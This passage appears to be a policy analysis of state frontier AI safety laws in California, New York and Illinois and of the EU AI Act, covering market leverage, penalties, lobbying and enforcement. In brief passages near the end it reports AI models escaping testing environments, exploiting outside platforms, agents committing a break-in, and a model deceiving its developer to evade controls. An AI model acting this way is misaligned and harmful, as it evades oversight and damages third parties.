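| Delay a release | Yes, unless the weights are downloadable |
| Add features, filters or notices for users | Yes, unless the weights are downloadable |

Training is the clearest case of an early fork. A developer trains one base model at great expense and serves it to everyone, so a rule about that run affects every user. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) describe a European example in *Global AI Governance Overview*. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models restricts which websites developers may copy for training, and they read that restriction as applying wherever the website is. Under that reading, an American company that trained on a pirate site in Ukraine could lose access to the EU market.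 But fine-tuning, which adjusts the base model afterward, is much cheaper than the main run, so a company could fine-tune a separate version for one state if that state's market justified it.

All three laws require a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights. A developer can't limit that security to one state. It may keep copies of the same weights in several data centers, and a thief needs only one, so guarding the copy in California better than the one in Virginia would be pointless.

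Much of the framework concerns how the company assesses a model before deciding whether to release it. The framework could in theory contain different promises for different states, but the company would gain little by assessing the same model twice to different standards. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois law will also examine policies that apply to the whole company. A developer can report incidents to Illinois and not to Ohio, but its monitoring has to cover everything because it can't know in advance which incidents will matter in Illinois.

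Whistleblower protection depends on where the employee works. A developer could offer an anonymous reporting channel to employees in California but not in Texas, though running one channel for the whole company is probably simpler.

Release dates and user-facing safeguards are the easiest to vary by state. A company that serves its model over the internet can block users in one state or give them a different version, though some will get around the block by disguising their location. Once the company publishes the model's weights for download, it loses this control everywhere.

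Most of the duties in the three current state laws fall in the upper part of the table. None of the laws prescribes a release date, a feature or a particular safeguard for users. This helps explain why developers have reason to comply company-wide, but they may not respond the same way to every future state rule.

Rules against releasing dangerous models are the most worrying case. If California banned developers from offering Californians a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer could comply by blocking California and releasing the model in the other 49 states. Californians would be hardly any safer, because an attacker could use the model in Nevada. California might avoid this by regulating the decision to release a model rather than its sale to Californians, since many of the leading companies make that decision in California. SB 53's definition of deployment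 would fit such a rule because it includes release to anyone anywhere. The rule would be much harder to justify in a state where a developer only has customers, and even California could face constitutional objections.

Indivisibility also makes it more expensive for a developer to stay in a state. If a state required developers to postpone their largest training runs by six months, a developer couldn't postpone them for that state's residents alone. It would have to accept the delay worldwide or leave the state. If the delay would cost it $5 billion and the state's customers were worth $100 million a year, it would surely leave, or sue. A state that imposes a costly indivisible rule therefore needs a market so valuable that developers would be very reluctant to leave it.

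### What has happened since the EU's rules began

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast three months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft AI Act they studied had no special duties for general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply the EU's rules worldwide for some foundation models, depending partly on whether the final act covered such models and whether compliance required splitting the EU and non-EU versions early in development. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* also appeared in 2022 and predicted a more limited Brussels effect.

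The final act did cover general-purpose models, and developers have had to meet its requirements for those models since August 2, 2025. The most visible response so far has been the fuller safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute found. These fit the forecast but are only weak evidence for it, because a framework published online is public everywhere, whether or not the developer wants to follow European rules outside Europe.

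A better test would be a duty that developers could easily confine to Europe. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, is an example from outside AI. It gave people in the EU the right to have their data erased and to take it to another service. Websites could have limited these rights to Europeans, but a 2019 study cited by Siegmann and Anderljung found that 58% of popular websites offered both to Americans. The rest offered Americans at most one. A divisible rule may therefore spread quite far, but it is unlikely to spread to every company, and erasing a user's data costs a company little compared with withholding a profitable model.

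### When other governments copy the rule

Companies may apply a state's rule everywhere, or other governments may copy it. Siegmann and Anderljung call the first a *de facto* effect and the second a *de jure* effect. People often confuse the two. R Street Institute, for example, warns that California's approach can spread to other states, but supports this by quoting lawyers who expect manufacturers to follow the most cautious jurisdiction. Manufacturers could do that without any other state passing a law.

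Both processes are under way for frontier AI. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then amended its act to align more closely with California's, and its legislators repeated some of California's findings almost word for word. Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from both states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Once companies follow one state's rule everywhere, a second state can adopt the same rule without adding much to their costs, which makes copying easier.

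It still matters whether other states copy a law that companies already follow nationwide. A developer that follows California's rule in Ohio by choice can stop at any time, and Ohio's attorney general can't do anything about it. If Ohio passes the same law, its attorney general can sue developers that break it, and the rule stays in force in Ohio even if California repeals its own.

But copies can differ, and a developer can follow one policy everywhere only if that policy satisfies every state. So far this is usually possible. A developer that reports an incident within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. If one state required developers to publish the details of a safety test and another required them to keep those details secret, though, no single policy could satisfy both.

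## Which markets give leverage?

A state has leverage over a developer when the developer would lose more by refusing to comply than by complying. The developer might lose customers, the benefits of having its head office and staff in the state, the use of data centers, or government contracts. California has more AI customers and more leading developers than any other state. Virginia and Texas have the most data centers. Every state can offer contracts, but they are worth little to the largest developers.

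### Do three states have 40% of the market?

The lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have 40% of the US AI market, with only about 20% of the population, seems to come from Senator Bill Cunningham, who led the Illinois Senate's package of AI bills. In May 2026 Cunningham said that "our three states will cover about 40% of the AI market" (Schweikert 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). Cunningham prefaced this with "we believe", cited no data, and didn't say whether "market" meant users, revenue or something else. By July, WTOP was attributing the figure to lawmakers in general.

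Claude usage data give a similar number. In September 2025, Anthropic published each state's share of US conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. California had 25.3%, New York had 9.3%, and the number of sampled conversations implies about 3.3% for Illinois, for a total of about 38%. Singulariki's *How the U.S. uses AI, by state*, an undated table of Anthropic's data, gives the same states 17.6%, 15.7% and 3.7%, or 37% in total. Nothing shows that the lawmakers used these figures, but they make 40% look plausible as a share of Claude's individual users.

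It is much less certain as a share of revenue. The data leave out business customers, who probably bring in most of Anthropic's money. Claude use may also be more concentrated in technology hubs than use of ChatGPT, which has far more users. OpenAI (2025) counted over nine million weekly ChatGPT users in California, the most of any state, but Sherwood News reports that California ranked only fourth in messages per person, and Illinois 13th. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use per person is becoming more even across the country, which should pull each state's share toward its share of the population.

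Economic output gives a lower estimate. Brookings put California's share of US GDP at 14.5% in 2024. New York has about 8% and Illinois about 4%, so the three together have roughly a quarter. Their share of AI revenue is probably between a quarter and 40%.

Illinois adds little to any of these totals. In Anthropic's data, Texas accounted for 6.7% of US Claude use and Virginia for 4.0%, so either state would have added more customers than Illinois did.

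### Head offices, data centers and state contracts

California's lead is greater in AI company headquarters than in customers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as California companies. Those four had about 90% of the combined computing capacity of the top five developers at the end of 2025. The fifth, SpaceXAI, belongs to a company based in Texas. California also has 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026). That count is less relevant to frontier AI, since most of the 50 are too small to train frontier models.

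A state has powers over a developer based there that it doesn't have over one that only has customers there. In 2025 OpenAI, which is based in California, incorporated in Delaware and controlled by a nonprofit, needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring plan. In a settlement with them, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model, and promised to stay in California. None of the three frontier laws requires a developer to give a committee that power. But few developers have a nonprofit parent, so states can rarely repeat this.

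Head offices also give developers leverage over the state, because they bring jobs and tax revenue. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the governors of California and New York were particularly sensitive to the risk that a strict law would reduce their states' gains from AI, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Newsom's office denied that any one company had outsized influence. Lehane has an interest in making OpenAI's lobbying look effective, but the concern is real. Newsom began his 2024 veto message on SB 1047 by noting how many leading AI companies California had.

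Data centers are spread more widely. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centers in Virginia used about 34 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 22 in Texas and 9 in California. These figures are old and cover every kind of data center, but many of the largest AI sites built since then are also outside California, in states such as Texas, Tennessee and Indiana.

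A state could refuse permits or electricity to a developer that wouldn't follow its rules. This threat is weak before construction, because the developer can build somewhere else and many states offer tax breaks to attract it. It is stronger once the developer has spent tens of billions of dollars on a data center it can't move. Tennessee, for example, might have considerable leverage over SpaceXAI, whose main sites are around Memphis, but hardly any over Google.

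State purchasing is the easiest leverage to use, since a state can decline to buy. In March 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order on the certification of AI vendors. It applies to companies anywhere in the country that want to sell to California agencies, but it doesn't reopen existing contracts and lacks the force of law, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* says the order gives AI rules enforcement power. This seems overstated, since the order asked two departments to recommend, within 120 days, certifications that the state may then add to its contracting process (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

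The money is also small. In June 2026 Anthropic agreed to sell Claude at half price to California's state agencies, cities and counties. If each of the roughly 250,000 state employees got an account at $15 a month, the state would pay $45 million a year, or about six hours of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate. A government contract is probably worth more than the revenue it brings in, because it may help win other customers. But the state also comes to depend on its supplier. The governor's office says the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53, is a partner in using Claude for cyber defense.

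### What would Anthropic lose by leaving?

If a state can bar developers that break its rule from its market, a developer should comply when leaving would lose it more profit than compliance would cost. A developer that stays should apply the rule everywhere when offering one version of its product costs less than offering two.

Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is an annual rate of $68 billion. It made an operating loss that quarter, but leaving California would still lose it money, because it would save only the cost of serving Californians and would still have to pay for training its models. If serving customers costs half of what they pay, the net loss from leaving would be half of Anthropic's California revenue.

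The location of revenue is harder to estimate, so the table uses two assumptions. The first is that revenue is distributed in the same proportions as Claude use. The United States had 21.6% of worldwide use in Anthropic's 2025 data, and California had 25.3% of US use, or about 5.5% of the worldwide total. The six EU countries among the 30 countries with the most use had about 9%, and the table assumes 10% for the whole EU. The second assumption is that US customers provide half of all revenue, because American businesses probably spend more than the usage figures suggest. The proportions among US states and among other countries stay the same as under the first assumption.

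| Market | Annual profit at risk if revenue follows use | Annual profit at risk if half of revenue is American |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| California, New York and Illinois | $2.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| European Union | $3.4 billion | $2.2 billion |

These figures may be too low. A bank with offices in San Francisco and Dallas might drop Claude altogether if only the Dallas office could use it, and rivals would gain the customers that Anthropic lost.

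Suppose that complying with the current state laws costs Anthropic $100 million a year, including audits and the fees that Illinois will charge to administer its act. That is probably much too high, but California's market alone would still be worth at least 19 times as much. Colorado, with about 2.4% of US Claude use, would be worth about $170 million a year on the first assumption, enough to justify compliance by itself. Wyoming would be worth about $22 million, which isn't enough. But if Wyoming copied California's law, complying there would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra.

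The number of states starts to matter when a rule is expensive. Suppose a rule costs Anthropic $5 billion a year worldwide, perhaps by delaying its largest training runs. If half its revenue is American and only California imposed the rule, Anthropic would leave California rather than comply. If all three states imposed it, Anthropic would stay, because the rule would still cost $5 billion and leaving would lose it $6.4 billion in profit. If its revenue is instead distributed like its usage, the three states would need the EU to impose the rule too, which would bring the profit at risk to $6.2 billion.

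Three states together can make it more expensive for a developer to leave, but they give it hardly any more reason than California alone to protect customers elsewhere. Suppose that a safeguard drives away 1% of business wherever Anthropic uses it, and that Anthropic's revenue in each place is proportional to use there. If only California required the safeguard, extending it to the rest of the world would cost Anthropic about $320 million a year in lost profit. If all three states required it, extending it would cost about $310 million. In either case, Anthropic would keep a separate version for the regulated states if it could do so for less than that.

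### Paying the fine instead

A developer that dislikes a state's frontier law currently has a third option. It can stay, break the law and pay the penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Power to take a model off the market |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No express power |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No express power |
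| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No express power |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its late-2026 rate. Three percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum. A developer can be penalized for more than one violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether publishing a report 30 days late counts as one violation or 30. Only the attorneys general can enforce the three state laws, and private citizens can't sue under them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

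Of these laws, Illinois's comes closest to a ban, because it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they operate a frontier model there. But this works like a business registration, so a developer could meet the requirement even if its model were dangerous. The version of New York's bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law dropped the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%.

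A court might still interrupt sales. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek orders against unlawful business practices, and a judge might order a developer to stop offering a new model until it had published the safety report that SB 53 requires. It would be much harder for a judge to use SB 53 to block a model's release merely because the model was dangerous, since the act doesn't prohibit dangerous models.

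The profit figures in the previous table therefore overstate the leverage that these laws give. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a developer that cared only about money would comply only if it expected at least a hundred maximum penalties a year in California. Developers presumably comply because it costs much less than that, and because open defiance would alarm their business customers and might lead legislators to pass a stricter law.

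This may be enough for rules about publishing documents, but it wouldn't be enough for a rule that costs developers billions. For such a rule, a state would need either the power to stop sales or fines that grow with the company. Even a fine of 3% of Anthropic's annual Californian revenue would be about $110 million, if California's share of revenue matches its share of use.

The EU has both. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider for refusing. The 3% is a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. But a developer that refuses to comply at least risks losing the European market, as the comply-or-leave calculation assumes.

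Italy has shown that the power to stop a service can give even a small market influence over what a developer offers elsewhere. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people across Europe to object to the use of their data in training. Italy had only 1.5% of worldwide Claude use in 2025, less than a third of California's share, and probably had a small share of ChatGPT's users too.

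### Do developers leave?

Developers have often delayed products in the EU, but the delays have usually ended. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023, then added the EU two months later. In 2024 Brookings warned that companies might leave California to avoid regulation, and gave Anthropic's limited business in the EU as an example. But Anthropic had launched Claude there a few weeks earlier, about ten months after its US launch.

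Meta went further in 2024, when it withheld the rights to use the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from people and companies based in the EU but still offered the text-only versions. A developer can withdraw one product without abandoning a market, so exit costs less than the calculation for Anthropic suggests. But most of these disputes concerned privacy law, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to rules on catastrophic risk.

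Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill covered companies that did business in the state, wherever they were based. Newsom vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

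Wiener's answer applies to the current laws too. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to comply with SB 53 unless it also stopped selling to Californians. SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, moved its head office from California to Texas for reasons unrelated to frontier AI law, but Californians can still use SpaceXAI's Grok models.

Leaving California could still weaken the state's power to protect whistleblowers and to regulate models that the company used only internally, because those rules depend more on where developers work than on where their customers live.

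So far, developers have found it easier to influence state laws than to escape them. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hired lobbyists in Illinois and supported SB 315. Politico reports that political groups backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races, more than ten times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

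OpenAI's support also has limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urges states to agree on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, but warns them against "policy creep" and says they shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews of models. The company's cooperation with the current laws is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a state rule that delayed a release or a training run.

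## Do three states already set a national standard?

The largest developers seem to follow one set of disclosure rules throughout the country. But of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, only California's rules were in force in early December 2026, and all three laws let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers and law firms have described these laws as close to national regulation, which is about half right. In May 2026 Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that the laws were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach", and in July the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that a "de facto national framework" was emerging from state capitals.

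### What the laws require, and from when

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using one template. Their definitions match almost word for word, but their duties and starting dates differ more. Each date below is the first of the month.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
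| Publish a report with each new frontier model | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, from January 2026 | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (large developers) | No duty | No duty | January 2028 |
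| Protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | No duty in the act | January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement (large developers) | No duty | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Published summaries disagree about two of these entries. New York's amended act doesn't require an audit, but some summaries list one, probably because an early version of the bill did require it. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, and some summaries give a single date for everything. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework without yet requiring it to have one. In practice, the developer can use the framework it wrote for California.

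A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. Illinois requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official might use that wording to challenge a vague framework that would pass in Illinois, though nobody has tested the difference yet.

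The report that accompanies a new model is less demanding. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that big developers already publish with most new models. Illinois also wants the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make companies easier to compare.

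When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. For other incidents, New York and Illinois will shorten the practical deadline from 15 days to three.

Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois apply mainly to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained a model and noticed something alarming might not qualify. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Both states require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, which O'Melveny describes for California. California also lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier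 Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so enforcing this part of SB 53 doesn't depend on the attorney general. Illinois protects more people because it also amended its general whistleblower law to bar retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's ordinary labor law.

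All three laws will probably cover in full the same five to eight companies that Brookings thought SB 53 would cover. Nobody has published an official count, partly because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. That should change in 2027, when New York and Illinois must start publishing lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists may leave out some important companies, because the test for a large developer is revenue. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework.

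### What developers follow nationwide

The best evidence for a national standard is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It applies to OpenAI's models above the legal thresholds, wherever their users live. OpenAI designed it to meet the baseline requirements of several frontier AI laws, but names only California's act and the EU's act (through the EU Code of Practice). Since the three state laws list the same topics, a framework written for California will probably satisfy New York and Illinois with few changes.

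Part of this standard comes from the EU. The framework's four risk categories include harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the EU code covers but the states' definition of catastrophic risk doesn't.

For cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable. Breaking this promise would violate SB 53. But the framework's section on accepting risk doesn't name a tier at which OpenAI would hold a model back, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment". An attorney general would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had judged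 wrongly.

The framework may also have a gap. The state laws require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they will circumvent oversight, but a stolen or misused internal model could be dangerous in other ways.

Another developer could choose different tiers, or accept more risk within each tier, and still comply fully. The states have standardized only the questions that a developer must answer in public. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* therefore urges other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Both could be right, but if legislators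 do not yet know enough to write good thresholds, it is premature to call the disclosure requirements a safety standard.

The companies distinguish between legal compliance and their own safety policies. OpenAI (2026) still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar distinction in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

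This division makes the state laws weaker than they look. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework", but if a company puts its most ambitious promises in a separate document, breaking one of them may not violate that duty. All three laws also prohibit misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the broken promise was such a statement, but the company could reply that it meant the promise when it made it. Making the framework enforceable therefore gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

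The national standard is also incomplete by OpenAI's own description. Only Illinois requires all three elements that Lehane considers essential (frameworks, incident reports and audits), and its first audits are more than a year away. Illinois might set the national standard for audits on its own, as California has done for frameworks.

OpenAI has an interest in the idea that state laws already set a national standard. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's federal blueprint would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Because the state laws are similar, that proposal looks like a summary of what the country has already accepted. Illinois lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.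 The laws are therefore similar partly because the companies asked for it.

Anthropic's support is harder to explain as an effort to keep rules light. Besides SB 315, it backed a stricter Illinois House bill that would have required companies to report incidents involving children and to write child protection plans for chatbots. The senator who sponsored a version of that bill dropped it in favor of SB 315 after negotiations identified some participants' "red lines". OpenAI and Anthropic are only two of the five largest US developers, and their endorsements don't show what the other three would accept.

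### Did the states lead or follow?

If the three laws mostly require what developers were already doing, their similarity shows little about the power of states. The history of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, suggests that existing practice explains much of the similarity.

SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, although SB 1047 covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. SB 1047 would have required much more. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have needed an outside audit every year and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough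 computing power to train a covered model.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then commissioned the expert report that became the basis for SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the size threshold he had criticized but dropped the release ban, the shutdown duty, the audits and the rules for cloud companies. His objection to size thresholds therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other, and the cost of the duties probably mattered more.

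Legislators also weakened SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost some of its safety and liability provisions because of lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS found that four measures recur in nearly all the state bills and international agreements it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had accepted all four about 16 months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic also published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating the state bills.

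Still, the laws did more than copy industry practice. The Seoul commitments didn't require developers to report incidents to a state agency by a deadline or to send officials regular summaries of the risks from unreleased models. California can also now penalize a developer that stops publishing its framework, which developers were free to do when the frameworks were voluntary.

The rules developers will accept can also change. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluations in 2025. A year later the Illinois House unanimously passed an audit requirement, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The shutdown duty may be returning as well. In June 2026 CSIS concluded that it had lost support, but by November experts advising Newsom wanted the state to be able to order emergency shutdowns. CSIS's finding describes which bills had passed by mid-2026, and it may not hold after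 a year of more serious incidents.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a record, and much of it is confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says the law's purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on government to verify what they disclose.

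Developers have published frameworks and model reports. OpenAI published its dedicated compliance document almost five months after the duty began, and seems to have relied on its Preparedness Framework until then.

Officials should have received more. If five to eight large developers each followed the law's default schedule and sent the Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal risks every three months, the office would have received 15 to 24 by the end of September. But developers can propose another schedule, and the California Legislature exempted both these summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law.

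Nobody outside government therefore knows how many incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized totals (Mayer Brown, 2025). The first is due from January 2027, New York's equivalent in January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

The totals may be small even if many things went wrong, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer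 in the required way.

Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Newsom's advisers now want broader incident reporting, and Ziosi urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public, but there has been at least one public accusation. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long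 periods. An attorney general who pursued such a case would have to prove what an unclear promise meant while the company that wrote it disputed that meaning. California did sue OpenAI in November over a break-in by the company's agents, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the main allegation was that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and SB 53 doesn't define adequate safeguards.

There is little public information about staffing. Encouragingly, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one person who has studied frontier AI policy closely. Developers are hiring from the same small group. Another of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI.

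Ziosi identifies three choices that California still has to make: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. Other states have already copied the law, even though these basic questions remain open. If California decides that frameworks need measurable thresholds, for example, developers will probably add them to the documents they use everywhere. If it accepts vague frameworks, New York could still ask for more detail, but it would be asking companies to change documents that California had already accepted.

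### What would a fourth or tenth state add?

An exact copy of California's law would cover hardly any new companies and give the public no new information. Even ten identical laws wouldn't make a vague framework more specific.

Another state could cover more developers by using a different test. Michigan's H.B. 4668, as introduced, defined large developers by their spending on computing instead of their revenue, so it could have covered well-funded startups with few sales, which the existing laws mostly miss.

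New duties could matter more than additional states adopting the existing ones, since developers apply most company-wide duties everywhere. Illinois was the third state to act, but its audit requirement is probably the most important change since California's law. The next state could define what makes a framework adequate, as NYU Stern recommends, or require developers to report a model's escape from testing even when nobody was injured. One state would be enough for either rule if developers would rather comply than leave the state or pay the penalty.

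States can also supply different parts of the same system. Illinois requires audits, but NYU Stern warns that AI auditors must improve their methods before they can meet the act's requirement for "generally accepted auditing standards". In California, Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If auditors on California's registry do the audits that Illinois requires, each state will have supplied part of a shared auditing system.

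Another state with an identical law is still useful because it adds an attorney general who can enforce it. California's might lack staff, have other priorities or hesitate to sue one of the state's biggest employers. With ten states, a developer would escape enforcement only if all ten attorneys general overlooked a violation. They could also share the cost of an investigation, as states often do in consumer protection cases. The first few extra enforcers probably add the most, because a tenth would do little more to deter a developer that already expects three competent ones to be watching.

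New York can add duties without a new statute, because its AI office can require further reporting or publication by regulation. The act specifically mentions information that developers gather after an incident. A small expert office with this power might change developers' behavior more than several legislatures that pass the same law and don't update it.

The number of states matters most in national politics. California, New York and Illinois have 95 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, but only 6 of the 100 in the Senate. Ten states would have 20 senators, each with a home-state law to defend or to use as a model. Small states have as many senators as large ones, even though losing their customers would barely affect a developer. But more laws also make conflicting requirements more likely, and such conflicts are the industry's main argument for preemption.

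The three states may also change the standard before other states join them. The November recommendations to Newsom would have California set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. These proposals go well beyond SB 53, and some go beyond SB 1047. If California adopted them, the three laws would no longer share one template, and developers that had praised the common approach would have to decide whether they still supported it. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to pursue the recommendations.

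### Which states might be next?

Michigan and Massachusetts had the most relevant bills in CSIS's comparison. Michigan's would require outside audits, which are Illinois's most distinctive requirement, so a second state could enforce that duty. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would only make developers disclose whether they had used outside evaluators, as California and New York do, so it would add little except another attorney general to enforce that rule. Neither bill was law by June 2026, and CSIS judged Michigan's to be far from final approval. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current legislative terms end around the new year will have to be reintroduced.

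In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed H.B. 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Axios reported in February that the White House had told Utah legislators it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. It didn't pass before the session ended in March. This suggests that Republican states may find it politically harder to copy California, even when the bill is modest and the sponsor is a Republican, though a single case doesn't prove that the White House's opposition was decisive.

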